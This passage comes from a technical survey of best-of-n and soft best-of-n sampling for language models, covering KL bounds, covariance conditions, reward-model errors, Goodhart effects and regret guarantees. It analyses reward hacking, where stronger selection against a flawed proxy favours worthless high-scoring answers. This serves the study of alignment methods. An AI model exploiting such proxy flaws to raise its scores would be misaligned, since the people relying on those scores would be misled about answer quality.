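With percentile scores, the right-hand side is 0.31 nats at β = 3 and 1.30 nats at β = 10. At n = 64, the logarithm of the cap is larger, at 2.74 nats for β = 3 and 4.16 nats for β = 10, because the cap allows for a pool in which one answer gets the top score and all the others score 0. Such a pool hardly ever occurs when scores are uniform.

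The same paper provides a way to estimate the divergence from the selection probabilities alone. For one pool, compute

D = log n − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the n selection probabilities. In the pool with scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 at β = 3, the entropy is 1.10 and D is 0.29 nats. Averaged over pools, D is never below the sampler's true divergence from the reference policy, and it exceeds the target's by less than log 2, about 0.69. A numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is really nearer 0.15.

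Phan and colleagues tested the estimate on a toy problem with eight possible answers, small enough to compute the true divergence exactly. They kept the reference policy fixed and moved the high scores from its common answers to its rare ones. The target's divergence rose considerably, and the average of D closely followed the sampler's true divergence. The logarithm of the cap stayed the same, since it depends only on n, β and the range of the scores. In these and similar tests, averaging D over 16 pools was enough for a reliable upper bound, and 64 pools gave almost the exact average. A modest amount of computation is therefore enough to measure how far soft selection moves a model on a given prompt.

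### Why long answers need more candidates

Choosing from a pool of whole answers is an inefficient way to improve a long text. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues show this in a simplified model where an answer consists of m independent parts and its score is the average of the parts' scores. Suppose each part is equally likely to be good, with score 1, or bad, with score 0. Among answers of ten parts, 5.5% have at least eight good ones, so a pool of 18 contains about one such answer on average. Among answers of 100 parts, only about one in 1.8 billion has at least 80 good ones. Good and bad parts tend to balance out in a long answer, so almost all long answers score close to the average, and choosing among them improves the score little.

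Selecting part by part avoids the problem. If we draw each part three times and keep a good version whenever there is one, 87.5% of the parts will be good, however long the answer is. This takes as much generation as three complete answers, though the reward model must score every part.

Soft selection has the same difficulty. To raise the share of good parts from 50% to 75%, the target must give each good part three times the weight of a bad one, as in the two-answer example above. This gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.131 nats per part. If the parts are independent, the total is 1.3 nats for 10 parts and 13.1 for 100. Phan and colleagues cite a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) draws to work, which is about 4 candidates for 10 parts and about 480,000 for 100.

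The bound that Mayrink Verdun and colleagues give for this model contains a mistake. If cv is the coefficient of variation of a single part's weight, the squared coefficient for the whole answer is (1 + cv²)^m − 1. They write cv^(2m), which is smaller. For two parts of the kind just described and n = 1, the divergence between target and sampler is at most 0.061 nats by their formula, but the true value is 0.262. Their conclusion still holds, because the number of candidates needed also grows exponentially with m under the correct expression.

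These figures are only indicative, because the parts of a real answer aren't independent. One wrong step in a proof, for example, can ruin everything that follows. The exponential growth also depends on requiring the same improvement in every part. With percentile scores and a fixed β, the target distribution diverges from the reference policy by the same amount for a sentence as for a long essay, and 64 candidates approximate the target equally well in both cases. But in the essay, the same amount of selection is spread over many more parts, so each improves less.

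### Selecting after every step

In practice, "part by part" usually means one reasoning step at a time. This requires a process reward model, which can score an unfinished answer. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, apply soft best-of-n to each step and save time by letting a small draft model write most of the candidates. For each step the procedure is as follows:

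1. The draft model π_S writes n versions of the next step.
2. The large model, which is the reference policy here, computes how likely it would have been to write each version. This is much faster than writing them, because it can process all the words of a version at once.
3. Each version receives the adjusted score r + (1/β)·log(π_ref/π_S), and the softmax picks one.
4. If the adjusted score of the chosen version is below a threshold, the large model writes n versions of its own and the softmax picks among those by the ordinary score.

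The adjustment in step 3 is again importance sampling. Exponentiating β times the adjusted score gives exp(β·r) × π_ref/π_S, where the ratio corrects for sampling from π_S instead of π_ref. Without the threshold, the distribution of the choice therefore approaches the large model's tilted distribution for that step as n grows.

The guarantee is far too weak to explain the experiments, however. For a divergence of ε, it requires at least (exp(2β) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1) candidates when scores go up to 1, even if the draft model is a perfect copy of the large one. Geuter and colleagues use β = 20, which requires more than 10¹⁸ candidates at ε = 0.1, but they draw at most 256. The guarantee also covers only one step. Tilting each step separately needn't produce the tilted distribution over whole answers, because a step that scores well may lead to poor continuations.

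Still, on five sets of reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics, the method was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the draft model alone and nearly as accurate as soft best-of-n with the large model. With a draft model of 1.7 billion parameters, a large model of 14 billion and n = 4, it took about 15 seconds per problem, compared with 21 for the large model alone. At n = 16, its accuracy was about 3% lower than the large model's. The comparison shows that drafting saves time, but it didn't include hard selection at each step, so we can't tell from it whether soft selection helped.

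There is better evidence on that question from Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*. Because their particle filter redraws all n partial answers after each step, a promising beginning can have several continuations while weaker ones still have some chance of surviving. They compared it with best-of-n and with DVTS, a form of beam search that also scores every step but always keeps the top-scoring continuations. Each method could generate 64 answers per problem, and the table gives the percentage solved of 500 competition problems:

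| Language model | One answer | Best-of-n | DVTS | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

For the two Llama models, selecting among steps instead of whole answers added 6 to 7 points, and replacing hard selection of steps with random selection added another 7 to 9. The gains for the specialized mathematics models were much smaller. DVTS and the particle filter also differ in how they divide the search into branches, so randomness may not explain all of the difference in the last column, but the direction is the same for all four models. Puri and colleagues attribute the advantage to errors in the reward model, since a deterministic search uses its scores as if they were correct.

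Improving the distribution that candidates are drawn from can also reduce the number needed. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models…*, add random noise to the model's internal state just before it chooses each word. They score the resulting answers, shift the center of the noise towards the values that scored well, and repeat. After 32 rounds of 32 answers, Llama-3-8B reached an average score of −1.39 on one set of prompts, compared with −2.38 for best-of-1,024. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new method's answers in 51% of comparisons and those of best-of-n in 42%. The method uses softmax weights to shift the noise in each round, but it returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 answers, so it finds high scores more efficiently but doesn't hedge against errors in them.

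## When softening raises the true reward

A sampler can gain the most proxy reward possible for its divergence from the reference policy and still return worse answers. Whether softening helps depends on how the true reward changes with the proxy reward, and Khalaf and colleagues reduce this question to the sign of a covariance.

### The covariance condition

Take one pool with scores r₁, …, rₙ and true rewards t₁, …, tₙ. Soft selection returns an answer with expected true reward Σ pᵢtᵢ, where the pᵢ are the softmax probabilities. If r̄ = Σ pⱼrⱼ is the expected score, differentiating the softmax gives

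dpᵢ/dβ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

A small increase in β thus moves probability from candidates that score below r̄ to candidates that score above it. Multiply by tᵢ and add up, and the expected true reward changes at the rate

Σ pᵢtᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = Cov(t, r),

the covariance of true reward and score within the pool, with each candidate weighted by its probability. Averaging over all the pools that the reference policy might produce gives the condition: raising β helps if the average within-pool covariance is positive and hurts if it is negative.

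It is easier to see what this means by writing the covariance as a sum over pairs of candidates:

Cov(t, r) = Σ pᵢpⱼ(tᵢ − tⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over i < j

A pair adds to the sum if the higher-scoring candidate is better and subtracts if it is worse. If the average true reward never falls as the score rises, then every pair contributes at least zero on average, whatever β is. Best-of-n is then at least as good as any softer rule with the same pool. Softening can help only if higher-scoring answers are worse on average over some range of scores.

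At β = 0, each answer in the pool has probability 1/n of being selected, and the average within-pool covariance is (1 − 1/n) times the covariance of true reward and score under the reference policy. So for any pool of two or more, raising β slightly above 0 increases the average true reward exactly when that covariance is positive. With percentile scores, best-of-2 improves on a single draw by exactly twice the same covariance, so a few scored answers are enough to test both methods when selection is weak.

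When β is very large, the rule almost always returns the top candidate, and the only pools that still matter are those whose two highest scores nearly tie. What counts is whether the true reward rises or falls where those near-ties occur. For percentile scores the calculation has a neat answer. Write t(u) for the average true reward at percentile u and V(n) for the average true reward of best-of-n. For n ≥ 3, the slope at large β has the same sign as

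t(1) − V(n−2)

The last increase in hardness raises the true reward only if the highest-ranked answers are better than what best-of-(n−2) returns on average. "Large" here means well above n, because the top percentiles in a pool are only about 1/n apart.

The main text of the paper by Khalaf and colleagues states the condition more loosely than its appendix. The looser version sets the covariance of true reward and score over all returned answers to zero. That covariance also includes differences between pools, which β can't change. With n = 1, for example, β has no effect, yet the looser formula gives the full covariance under the reference policy. The two versions agree only in the limit of large pools, where all pools look alike.

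### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose that the reference policy gives three kinds of answer to some prompt:

| Kind | Probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Faulty | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |

The reward model correctly ranks 99% of answers relative to one another, and its average score equals the average true reward (0.535). Its only error is that it gives high scores to a rare kind of worthless answer.

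Best-of-n returns a faulty answer whenever the pool contains one. It returns an ordinary answer only if the whole pool is ordinary, and a good one otherwise. Its average true reward is therefore

0.9 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.4 × 0.89ⁿ

For soft selection, take the limit of unlimited candidates, where the output follows the tilted distribution.

| Rule | Ordinary | Good | Faulty | Average score | Average true reward |
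|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Best-of-15 | 17% | 69% | 14% | 0.776 | 0.704 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.1% | 53% | 47% | 0.895 | 0.473 |
| Best-of-256 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 0.985 | 0.069 |
| Soft, β = 3 | 75% | 21% | 4% | 0.581 | 0.564 |
| Soft, β = 6 | 52% | 36% | 12% | 0.666 | 0.583 |
| Soft, β = 10 | 20% | 46% | 34% | 0.807 | 0.514 |

With hard selection, the true reward peaks at n = 15, and from n = 52 on it is lower than with no selection. With soft selection, it peaks near β = 6. At β = 0, the pairs of a good and an ordinary answer contribute +0.0107 to the covariance, while the pairs with a faulty answer contribute −0.0024, so selection helps. As β grows, faulty answers become more common until their pairs cancel the gain. If faulty answers replaced enough ordinary ones to make up more than about 4.4% of the reference policy's output, instead of 1%,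 the covariance would be negative from the start and any β above zero would lower the true reward.

Softening helps when the pool is too large. With 64 candidates, soft selection reaches a true reward of about 0.59 at a β between 7 and 8, against 0.473 for hard selection. But best-of-15 reaches 0.704 with less than a quarter of the candidates. Best-of-15 raises the probability of good answers 35 times as much as that of ordinary ones, and the probability of faulty answers only twice as much as that of good ones. For soft selection at β = 6, these factors are 6 and 3.3, because the score gap between good and faulty answers is two thirds as large as the gap between ordinary and good ones.

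That comparison depends on how much the proxy overrates the faulty answers. If they scored 0.85 instead of 1.0, the ranking would stay the same, and so would every best-of-n result, but soft selection with unlimited candidates would peak at about 0.725, above anything best-of-n can reach. With percentile scores and ties broken at random, the peak is 0.698 at β ≈ 16, almost the same as best-of-15. Whether softening beats drawing fewer candidates therefore depends on the score gaps as well as the ranking.

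### Four shapes

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways the true reward can respond to stronger selection. Yano and colleagues find the same four for best-of-n on problems with right and wrong answers, and tie each to two conditions. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 helps if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. The effect of very large n depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the very highest scores.

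| Shape | Name in Khalaf and colleagues | A right answer outscores a wrong one | Kind that dominates the top scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Monotonic improvement | More than half the time | Right |
| Rise, then fall | Reward hacking | More than half the time | Wrong |
| Fall, then rise | Reward grokking | Less than half the time | Right |
| Steady loss | Immediate decline | Less than half the time | Wrong |

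The pattern that Yano and colleagues often found in real scores, a higher mean for right answers but a wider spread for wrong ones, produces the rise and fall if both kinds of score are normally distributed. They estimate that the wrong answers' best score catches up at around

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

When the means are one point apart, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 260 if they differ by 0.3. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore change n* greatly, so the formula only roughly locates the crossover and does not give the exact best n.

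Real reward models show at least three of the shapes. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 13 reward models on five public tasks in *Whether or Where?*, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2, then fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three other models, accuracy started falling with the first extra candidate and dropped 7.6 to 17.1 points in total. This kind of failure appeared on only one of the five tasks, so it looks fairly rare, at least for n up to 32.

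What sort of error produces the fall? Independent, normally distributed noise does not, as Gao and colleagues showed, and Gui and colleagues add that a true reward with an upper limit then keeps rising towards that limit. They also analyse independent noise with thicker tails:

- With Laplace noise, the true reward levels off. If half the answers are right, a right answer adds one point to the score and the noise has scale 1, then even the highest-scoring answers are right only 73% of the time.
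- With heavy-tailed noise such as Student's t, it eventually falls back to the average of the reference policy. Extreme scores are then almost all due to extreme errors, which good and bad answers are equally likely to have.

When the proxy's errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and half the answers are right, the best n is 11 whether the noise has scale 1 or 3. The scale mainly affects the height of the peak in true reward. If even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors is mixed into normally distributed ones, the true reward eventually returns to the average as n grows, though a smaller share delays this.

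Softening can't raise the true reward when the noise is normal or Laplace, because the average true reward never falls as the score rises. Errors that depend on quality can lower the true reward more than any of these. If the noise is normal but widest for the worst answers, the true reward can end up below that of a random draw.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a different test for the four shapes, based on whether the true reward rises or falls with the percentile at the two ends of the ranking. The test misclassifies their own toy example, where the true reward at percentile u is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). Their table lists this curve as immediate decline because it is flat at u = 0 and falls at u = 1. Yet by their formula, the average true reward of best-of-n climbs from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 and 13 before it declines. The test fails because it uses the slope at u = 0, while even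 a single draw is spread over all percentiles. The covariance under the reference policy gives the right sign for the first step.

### Can there be more than one peak?

The paper's best-known claim is that these four shapes are the only ones. Its first theorem states that for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The conference slides state the result for every "greedy" method, one that favors higher proxy rewards more as its parameter grows. The abstract calls the rise and fall "inevitable" for a broad class of methods.

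As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for percentiles from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 0.999 to 0.9999, and 0 everywhere else. The winner's percentile lies below u with probability uⁿ, so the average true reward of best-of-n is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 0.9999ⁿ − 0.999ⁿ

| n | 1 | 3 | 45 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.401 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.697 | 0.007 |

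The curve rises, falls, rises again to a higher peak and falls again. Someone who stopped at the first decline would settle for n = 3. Soft selection on percentiles with unlimited candidates follows the same pattern, with values of 0.551 at β = 3.5, 0.051 at β = 45 and 0.697 at β = 2,500.

The mistake is in how the proof uses a theorem about sign changes. Treating n as continuous, the derivative of the average true reward is

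∫ t(u) · (1/n + log u) · n·u^(n−1) du

The proof doesn't establish that the derivative changes sign at most once as n varies. The theorem it uses, as stated in *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021), is about averaging one fixed function over a family of distributions, but here the function depends on n. For a given n, the factor 1/n + log u is negative below u = exp(−1/n) and positive above it, so t(u)·(1/n + log u) changes sign at most once in u. But that crossing point moves from 0.717 at n = 3 to 0.978 at n = 45 and 0.9996 at n = 2,500, and the derivative can change sign again as the crossing point passes each band of good answers.

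Gui and colleagues prove a version that works. They write the gain from one more candidate as

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dt(u)

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the current winner lies below percentile u and the new candidate above it, and dt(u) is the change in true reward at that point. Only dt(u) changes sign, and it doesn't depend on n, so the theorem applies. The expected true reward of best-of-n, as a function of n, can have no more turning points than the true reward has as a function of the percentile. In the example above, both have three.

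The single-peak claim for best-of-n has a short direct proof when the true reward rises to a single peak at percentile u* and then falls, as in the toy example of Khalaf and colleagues. If the gain from an extra candidate is divided by u*ⁿ, the contributions from below the peak shrink as n grows, and the losses from above it grow. So once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one will help.

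Even with that restriction, the result doesn't extend to every greedy method. The paper assumes total positivity of order 2, meaning that a higher setting always makes higher scores relatively more likely. But according to *On Preserving or Reversing Higher-Order Unimodality and Convexity by Sign-Regular Kernels* (2025), preserving a single peak requires total positivity of order 3, a stronger condition. Best-of-n is totally positive of every order, but other methods may not be.

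Averaging over prompts can produce a second peak even when no single prompt has one, so a second peak doesn't depend on the seemingly contrived case of a reward model whose ranking alternates between good and bad bands for one prompt. If half the prompts have the lower band of good answers and the other half have the upper band, each group has a single peak, and the average over all prompts has both peaks at half the height. Gui and colleagues warn of this for mixtures of easy prompts that peak early and hard prompts that peak late, and recommend looking at such groups separately.

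Even if the true reward has only risen with n so far, it may still fall at larger n. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a change confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking alters the average true reward of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. Suppose the top 1 in 100,000 answers exploit a flaw in the reward model. At n = 1,000 they lower the average by at most 0.01, which few experiments would detect, but best-of-200,000 would return one of them 86% of the time. Softening has an advantage here because it caps how much likelier any answer can become. At β = 3 with percentile scores, it would return one of these answers at most about 1 time in 5,000, however large the pool.

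### Why the guarantee does not cover soft selection

Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their guarantee does not hold for soft best-of-n, though they invoke it in the main text for all their methods. With unlimited candidates and percentile scores, a single-peaked true reward gives a single-peaked curve in β, because the tilted distribution also meets the stronger condition. With a finite pool, this can fail even when there are only two candidates.

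Let the reference policy give answers with scores 0, 0.3 and 1.0 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let their true rewards be 0.5, 1 and 0. The true reward rises with the score and then falls, so it has a single peak. Soft best-of-2 gives

| β | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.599 | 0.622 | 0.630 |

The curve has a trough where we would expect a peak from the theorem, and moderate softening is worse than either a random pick or hard selection. This is because a moderate β already strongly favors the worthless answer, which scores at least 0.7 above the others, but barely separates the two lower-scoring kinds, which are 0.3 apart. Raising β further does little additional harm and keeps improving the choice between those two.

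Percentile scores make the problem smaller but don't remove it. If the true reward is 0 up to percentile 0.1, 1 from there to 0.5 and 0.3 above that, soft best-of-2 again does worst at a finite β, though its expected true reward there is less than 0.001 below that of hard selection. The covariance can therefore be zero at a minimum of the expected true reward as well as at a maximum. This matters for HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, because it searches for such a zero.

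## What can be guaranteed when the reward model errs

In the examples so far, we knew exactly which answers the reward model overrated. A user rarely does, and would prefer a guarantee that depends only on the size of the errors. Aminian and colleagues prove such bounds for soft and hard selection. The bounds favor softening when the proxy is inaccurate, but they are too loose to show which method performs better.

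### Regret, tilted error and coverage

For a single prompt, r̂ is the proxy reward and r* is the true reward, both expressed as percentile scores. A sampler's regret is how far its expected true reward falls below that of the best possible policy. The best policy always returns an answer with true reward 1, so regret is 1 minus the sampler's expected true reward. Regret can't exceed 1, and a single random draw has a regret of 0.5.

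Aminian and colleagues measure the proxy's inaccuracy by the tilted error,

ε_β = (1/β) · log E[ exp( β·(r* − r̂)² ) ],

where the average runs over the reference policy's answers. As β approaches 0, this becomes the mean squared error. Raising β gives large errors more weight, and in the limit only the largest squared error counts.

For an example, suppose the reward model moves the worst fraction f of answers to the top of its ranking and otherwise keeps the correct order. It then overrates each of those answers by 1 − f and underrates all the others by f. The table gives the square root of the tilted error, which is in the same units as the scores:

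| Faulty share f | β = 0 | β = 3 | β = 10 | β = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

A small β makes the tilted error much smaller when faults are rare, but only slightly smaller when they are common.

In a 2025 workshop version of the paper, Aminian and colleagues used raw scores to measure the proxy's error. A proxy equal to the square of the true reward would be inaccurate by that measure, even though it ranks every answer correctly. Its error would be zero if measured with percentiles instead.

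Coverage measures how rarely the reference policy gives a top-scoring answer. It is 1 divided by the total probability of the top-scoring answers, so if they make up one draw in 20, coverage is 20. C* is the coverage of the truly best answers, and Ĉ is the coverage of the answers the proxy scores highest.

### The bounds for soft and hard selection

For soft best-of-n at any β > 0, the theorem states

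regret ≤ √ε_β · (√Ĉ + √C*) + √( 2·log(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/n) ) + log(C*)/β

The bound for best-of-n follows by letting β go to infinity:

regret ≤ √ε_∞ · (√Ĉ + √C*) + √( 2·log(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/n) )

The proof moves from the best policy to the actual sampler in three steps:

1. Replace the best policy with the distribution tilted by the true reward. That distribution maximizes expected reward minus KL/β, and the best policy can have a divergence of log C*, so the loss is at most log(C*)/β.
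2. Replace the true reward with the proxy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this loss to the square root of the tilted error times the coverage factors.
3. Replace the tilted distribution with a pool of n candidates. This loss follows from the convergence bound of Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, and it vanishes as n grows.

Softening thus replaces the worst-case error in the bound with a milder average, but adds a term of log(C*)/β. At a coverage of C* = 20, the added term is 1.0 at β = 3 and 0.3 at β = 10. If the proxy is perfect, both error terms are zero and hard selection has the smaller bound at every β, which agrees with the covariance condition.

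### Why a smaller bound does not mean better performance

A regret bound is informative only if it is below 1, and coverage makes this very hard. Suppose both coverages are one million, which is modest for long texts. The factor √Ĉ + √C* is then 2,000, so the tilted error must be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. For hard selection, the reward model must therefore not misplace any answer by more than 0.0005 on the percentile scale. The finite-pool term also stays above 1 until n exceeds about 1.5 million. If the percentiles are exactly uniform, as the paper assumes, the top answers have probability zero and the bounds are infinite.

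Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a case where answers with a combined probability of 1/M are good and all others are equally bad. Even with a perfect proxy, any method that only samples and scores needs on the order of M draws to find a good answer. But when rewards are percentiles, missing the best answers adds little regret. Best-of-64 with a perfect proxy has a regret of about 0.015, while the bound on its regret at a coverage of one million is 4.4.

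The numerical example in the paper has the same problem. It uses rewards of 0 or 1, coverages of 20, 256 candidates and a proxy that is wrong on 5% of answers. The bound for soft selection is lowest at β = 1.9, where it is about 5.2, compared with 9.3 for hard selection. Soft selection's actual regret is much higher, though Aminian and colleagues take its smaller bound as confirmation that softening balances the two risks. For the proxy to have a coverage of 20, half of its errors must be good answers scored 0 and half bad answers scored 1. Half of the answers it scores 1 are then good, compared with 2.6% of those it scores 0. Hard selection almost always returns an answer scored 1 and has a regret of 0.50. Soft selection at β = 1.9 returns such an answer only about a quarter of the time and has a regret of about 0.85.

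The argument that some finite β gives the greatest advantage is also incomplete. With unlimited candidates, soft selection has the smaller bound when

g(β) = β·(√ε_∞ − √ε_β)

exceeds log(C*)/(√Ĉ + √C*). The paper states that g is zero at β = 0 and at infinity, so that it must peak in between. But let p be the reference policy's probability of the answers with the largest error. It follows from the definition of the tilted error that β(ε_∞ − ε_β) rises to log(1/p), so g tends to log(1/p)/(2√ε_∞), which is positive unless all answers have equally large errors. With finitely many answers g does have a peak, because it approaches this limit from above. However, the peak tells us only how the two bounds compare, and the β there need not be a good choice in practice.

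The paper also proves lower bounds on regret. A lower bound on regret is a minimum loss, so a higher one is worse, although the paper's discussion treats it as better. For best-of-32, the lower bound is positive only if the worst percentile error is below about 0.03. Otherwise it is negative and adds nothing, since regret can't be negative.

### A tighter guarantee for percentile scores

Percentiles allow a simpler argument that avoids the coverage of the top answers. Let w be the factor by which a sampler changes an answer's probability, and let δ be the root mean squared error of the proxy percentiles. Both r̂ and r* average 0.5 under the reference policy, so the errors there average zero. The sampler's average overestimate is therefore the reference policy's average of (w − 1)(r̂ − r*), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

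expected true reward ≥ expected proxy percentile − δ · CV(w)

Here CV(w) is the standard deviation of w, which has a mean of 1. For best-of-n it equals (n − 1)/√(2n − 1), and for the tilted distribution its square is (β/2)·coth(β/2) − 1. The guaranteed true reward is then:

| Rule | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.661 | 0.544 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.709 | 0.492 |
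| Best-of-64 | 0.426 | none |
| Soft, β = 3, unlimited candidates | 0.638 | 0.533 |
| Soft, β = 8.5, unlimited candidates | 0.702 | 0.468 |

With a large pool, soft selection has a much higher guarantee than hard selection, but hard selection with a small pool has a slightly higher guarantee than either. For δ = 0.10, the best guarantee is 0.709 with hard selection, 0.702 with soft selection, and 0.716 with χ²-regularised selection, which penalizes CV(w) directly.

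Realistic errors are closer to those in the last column. If the true and proxy rankings are related like two correlated normal variables, δ = 0.23 corresponds to a reward model that picks the better of two answers about 75% of the time. The guarantee is then barely above 0.5, the value for a random draw. Actual performance may be much better, since the inequality allows for the most damaging arrangement of errors.

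A user also has to measure δ under the conditions where the reward model will be used. Gui and colleagues used different input formats to score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model received both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and then hardly changed. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The fall largely disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format, so missing information alone doesn't explain the fall.

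### Heavy-tailed errors

Raw scores have no fixed upper limit, so a few enormous errors can make a policy's average score arbitrarily high even when its KL divergence from the reference policy is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed scores, whose probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. Their version for language models also requires the score to depend only on the finished text.

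The construction raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score, while the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. Suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and take c = 10. With t = 10,000, the new policy gives scores above t once in 1,000 answers, which adds about 15 to the average with a divergence of 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

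If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that diverges very little from the reference policy can't have a much higher true reward, so nearly all of its gain in proxy reward is error. This result holds even if errors aren't independent of quality, but it shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them.

Soft best-of-n on raw heavy-tailed scores fails differently. The average of exp(β·r) is infinite for every β > 0, so the sampler has no tilted distribution to approach. Under the 1/x³ tail, the top two scores in a pool of 1,000 are typically near 10 and 8. At β = 3, the sampler is then about 500 times as likely to select the top candidate as the runner-up. The gap between the top two scores widens as the pool grows, so at any fixed β, soft best-of-n turns into hard best-of-n.

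Even hard selection offers some protection, because it can make no answer more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to bound the increase in average proxy reward. If the probability of a score above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, the increase under best-of-n is at most of order (log n)^(1/θ). The bound covers heavy tails with θ below 1, but not power laws such as Student's t. It also limits only the proxy reward, and the true reward may not improve at all.

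Extreme selection can be useless or harmful, depending on the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these cases weak and strong Goodhart in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and trace the difference to the tail of the error. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that the relation between error and quality also matters. In one example, true quality is exponentially distributed and errors tend to be larger when quality is lower. Quality averages 1 overall, but only 0.2 among answers with an error of 10, so selecting for large errors selects for bad answers. In a light-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues, errors are normally distributed and affect only middling answers, and extreme selection returns quality to its average.

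Using percentiles prevents the runaway scores, so the tilted distribution exists again. Best-of-n still returns the same answers, so the benefit comes from combining percentiles with a moderate β. At β = 10, about 10% of the output comes from the top 1% of the ranking, compared with almost all of it under best-of-1,000.

Clipping raw scores at a maximum changes best-of-n because all answers above the limit tie. With a large pool and random tie-breaking, hard selection becomes a random draw from the reference policy's answers above the limit. This helps if the extreme scores are errors but discards useful information if they are accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would no longer respond to huge gains and losses if its reward were clipped.

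Their measurements suggest that heavy tails were not a serious problem in the reward models they tested. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. But a sample can't rule out a heavy tail that begins further out. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 candidates, Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom always produced a decline in true reward. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced no decline, though in theory they must produce one at far larger n.

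### Faults that the reference policy often produces

Soft selection limits how much more likely a bad answer becomes, but this helps little if the answer is already common. For the earlier reward model, which ranks the worst fraction f of answers at the top, the table gives the share of returned answers that are faulty, with the average true reward in brackets. The columns for soft selection assume unlimited candidates.

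| Faulty share in the reference policy | Soft, β = 3 | Soft, β = 10 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% (0.717) | 1.0% (0.891) | 6% (0.924) |
| 1% | 3% (0.698) | 10% (0.815) | 47% (0.520) |
| 20% | 47% (0.444) | 86% (0.235) | 100% (0.185) |

Softening helps most in the middle row, where faults are rare in single answers but common in pools of 64. In the top row, faults are so rare that hard selection still does better. In the bottom row, both settings of β are worse than a random draw, and no β achieves more than 0.5003. Once the faulty share exceeds about 21%, any β above 0 lowers the true reward.

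Setting β to 0 doesn't remove the faults either, because it returns the reference policy's answers, 20% of which are faulty. A penalty for departing from the reference policy can't correct an error that the policy often makes. If a model often writes plausible programs that fail on unusual inputs, and the reward model scores them highly, fixing the problem requires a better reward model, a better reference policy or a separate check such as running the programs.

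### When the target is itself a tilted distribution

Errors look much less harmful if the goal is to sample from a tilted distribution rather than to find the best answer. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) study this goal in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*. Their target is the reference distribution tilted by the unknown true reward, and the learner samples from the reference distribution tilted by its current estimate of that reward. They define regret as the KL divergence from the learner's distribution to the target, divided by β. This equals the learner's shortfall from the highest possible value of expected true reward minus KL/β, where KL is now the divergence from the learner's distribution to the reference.

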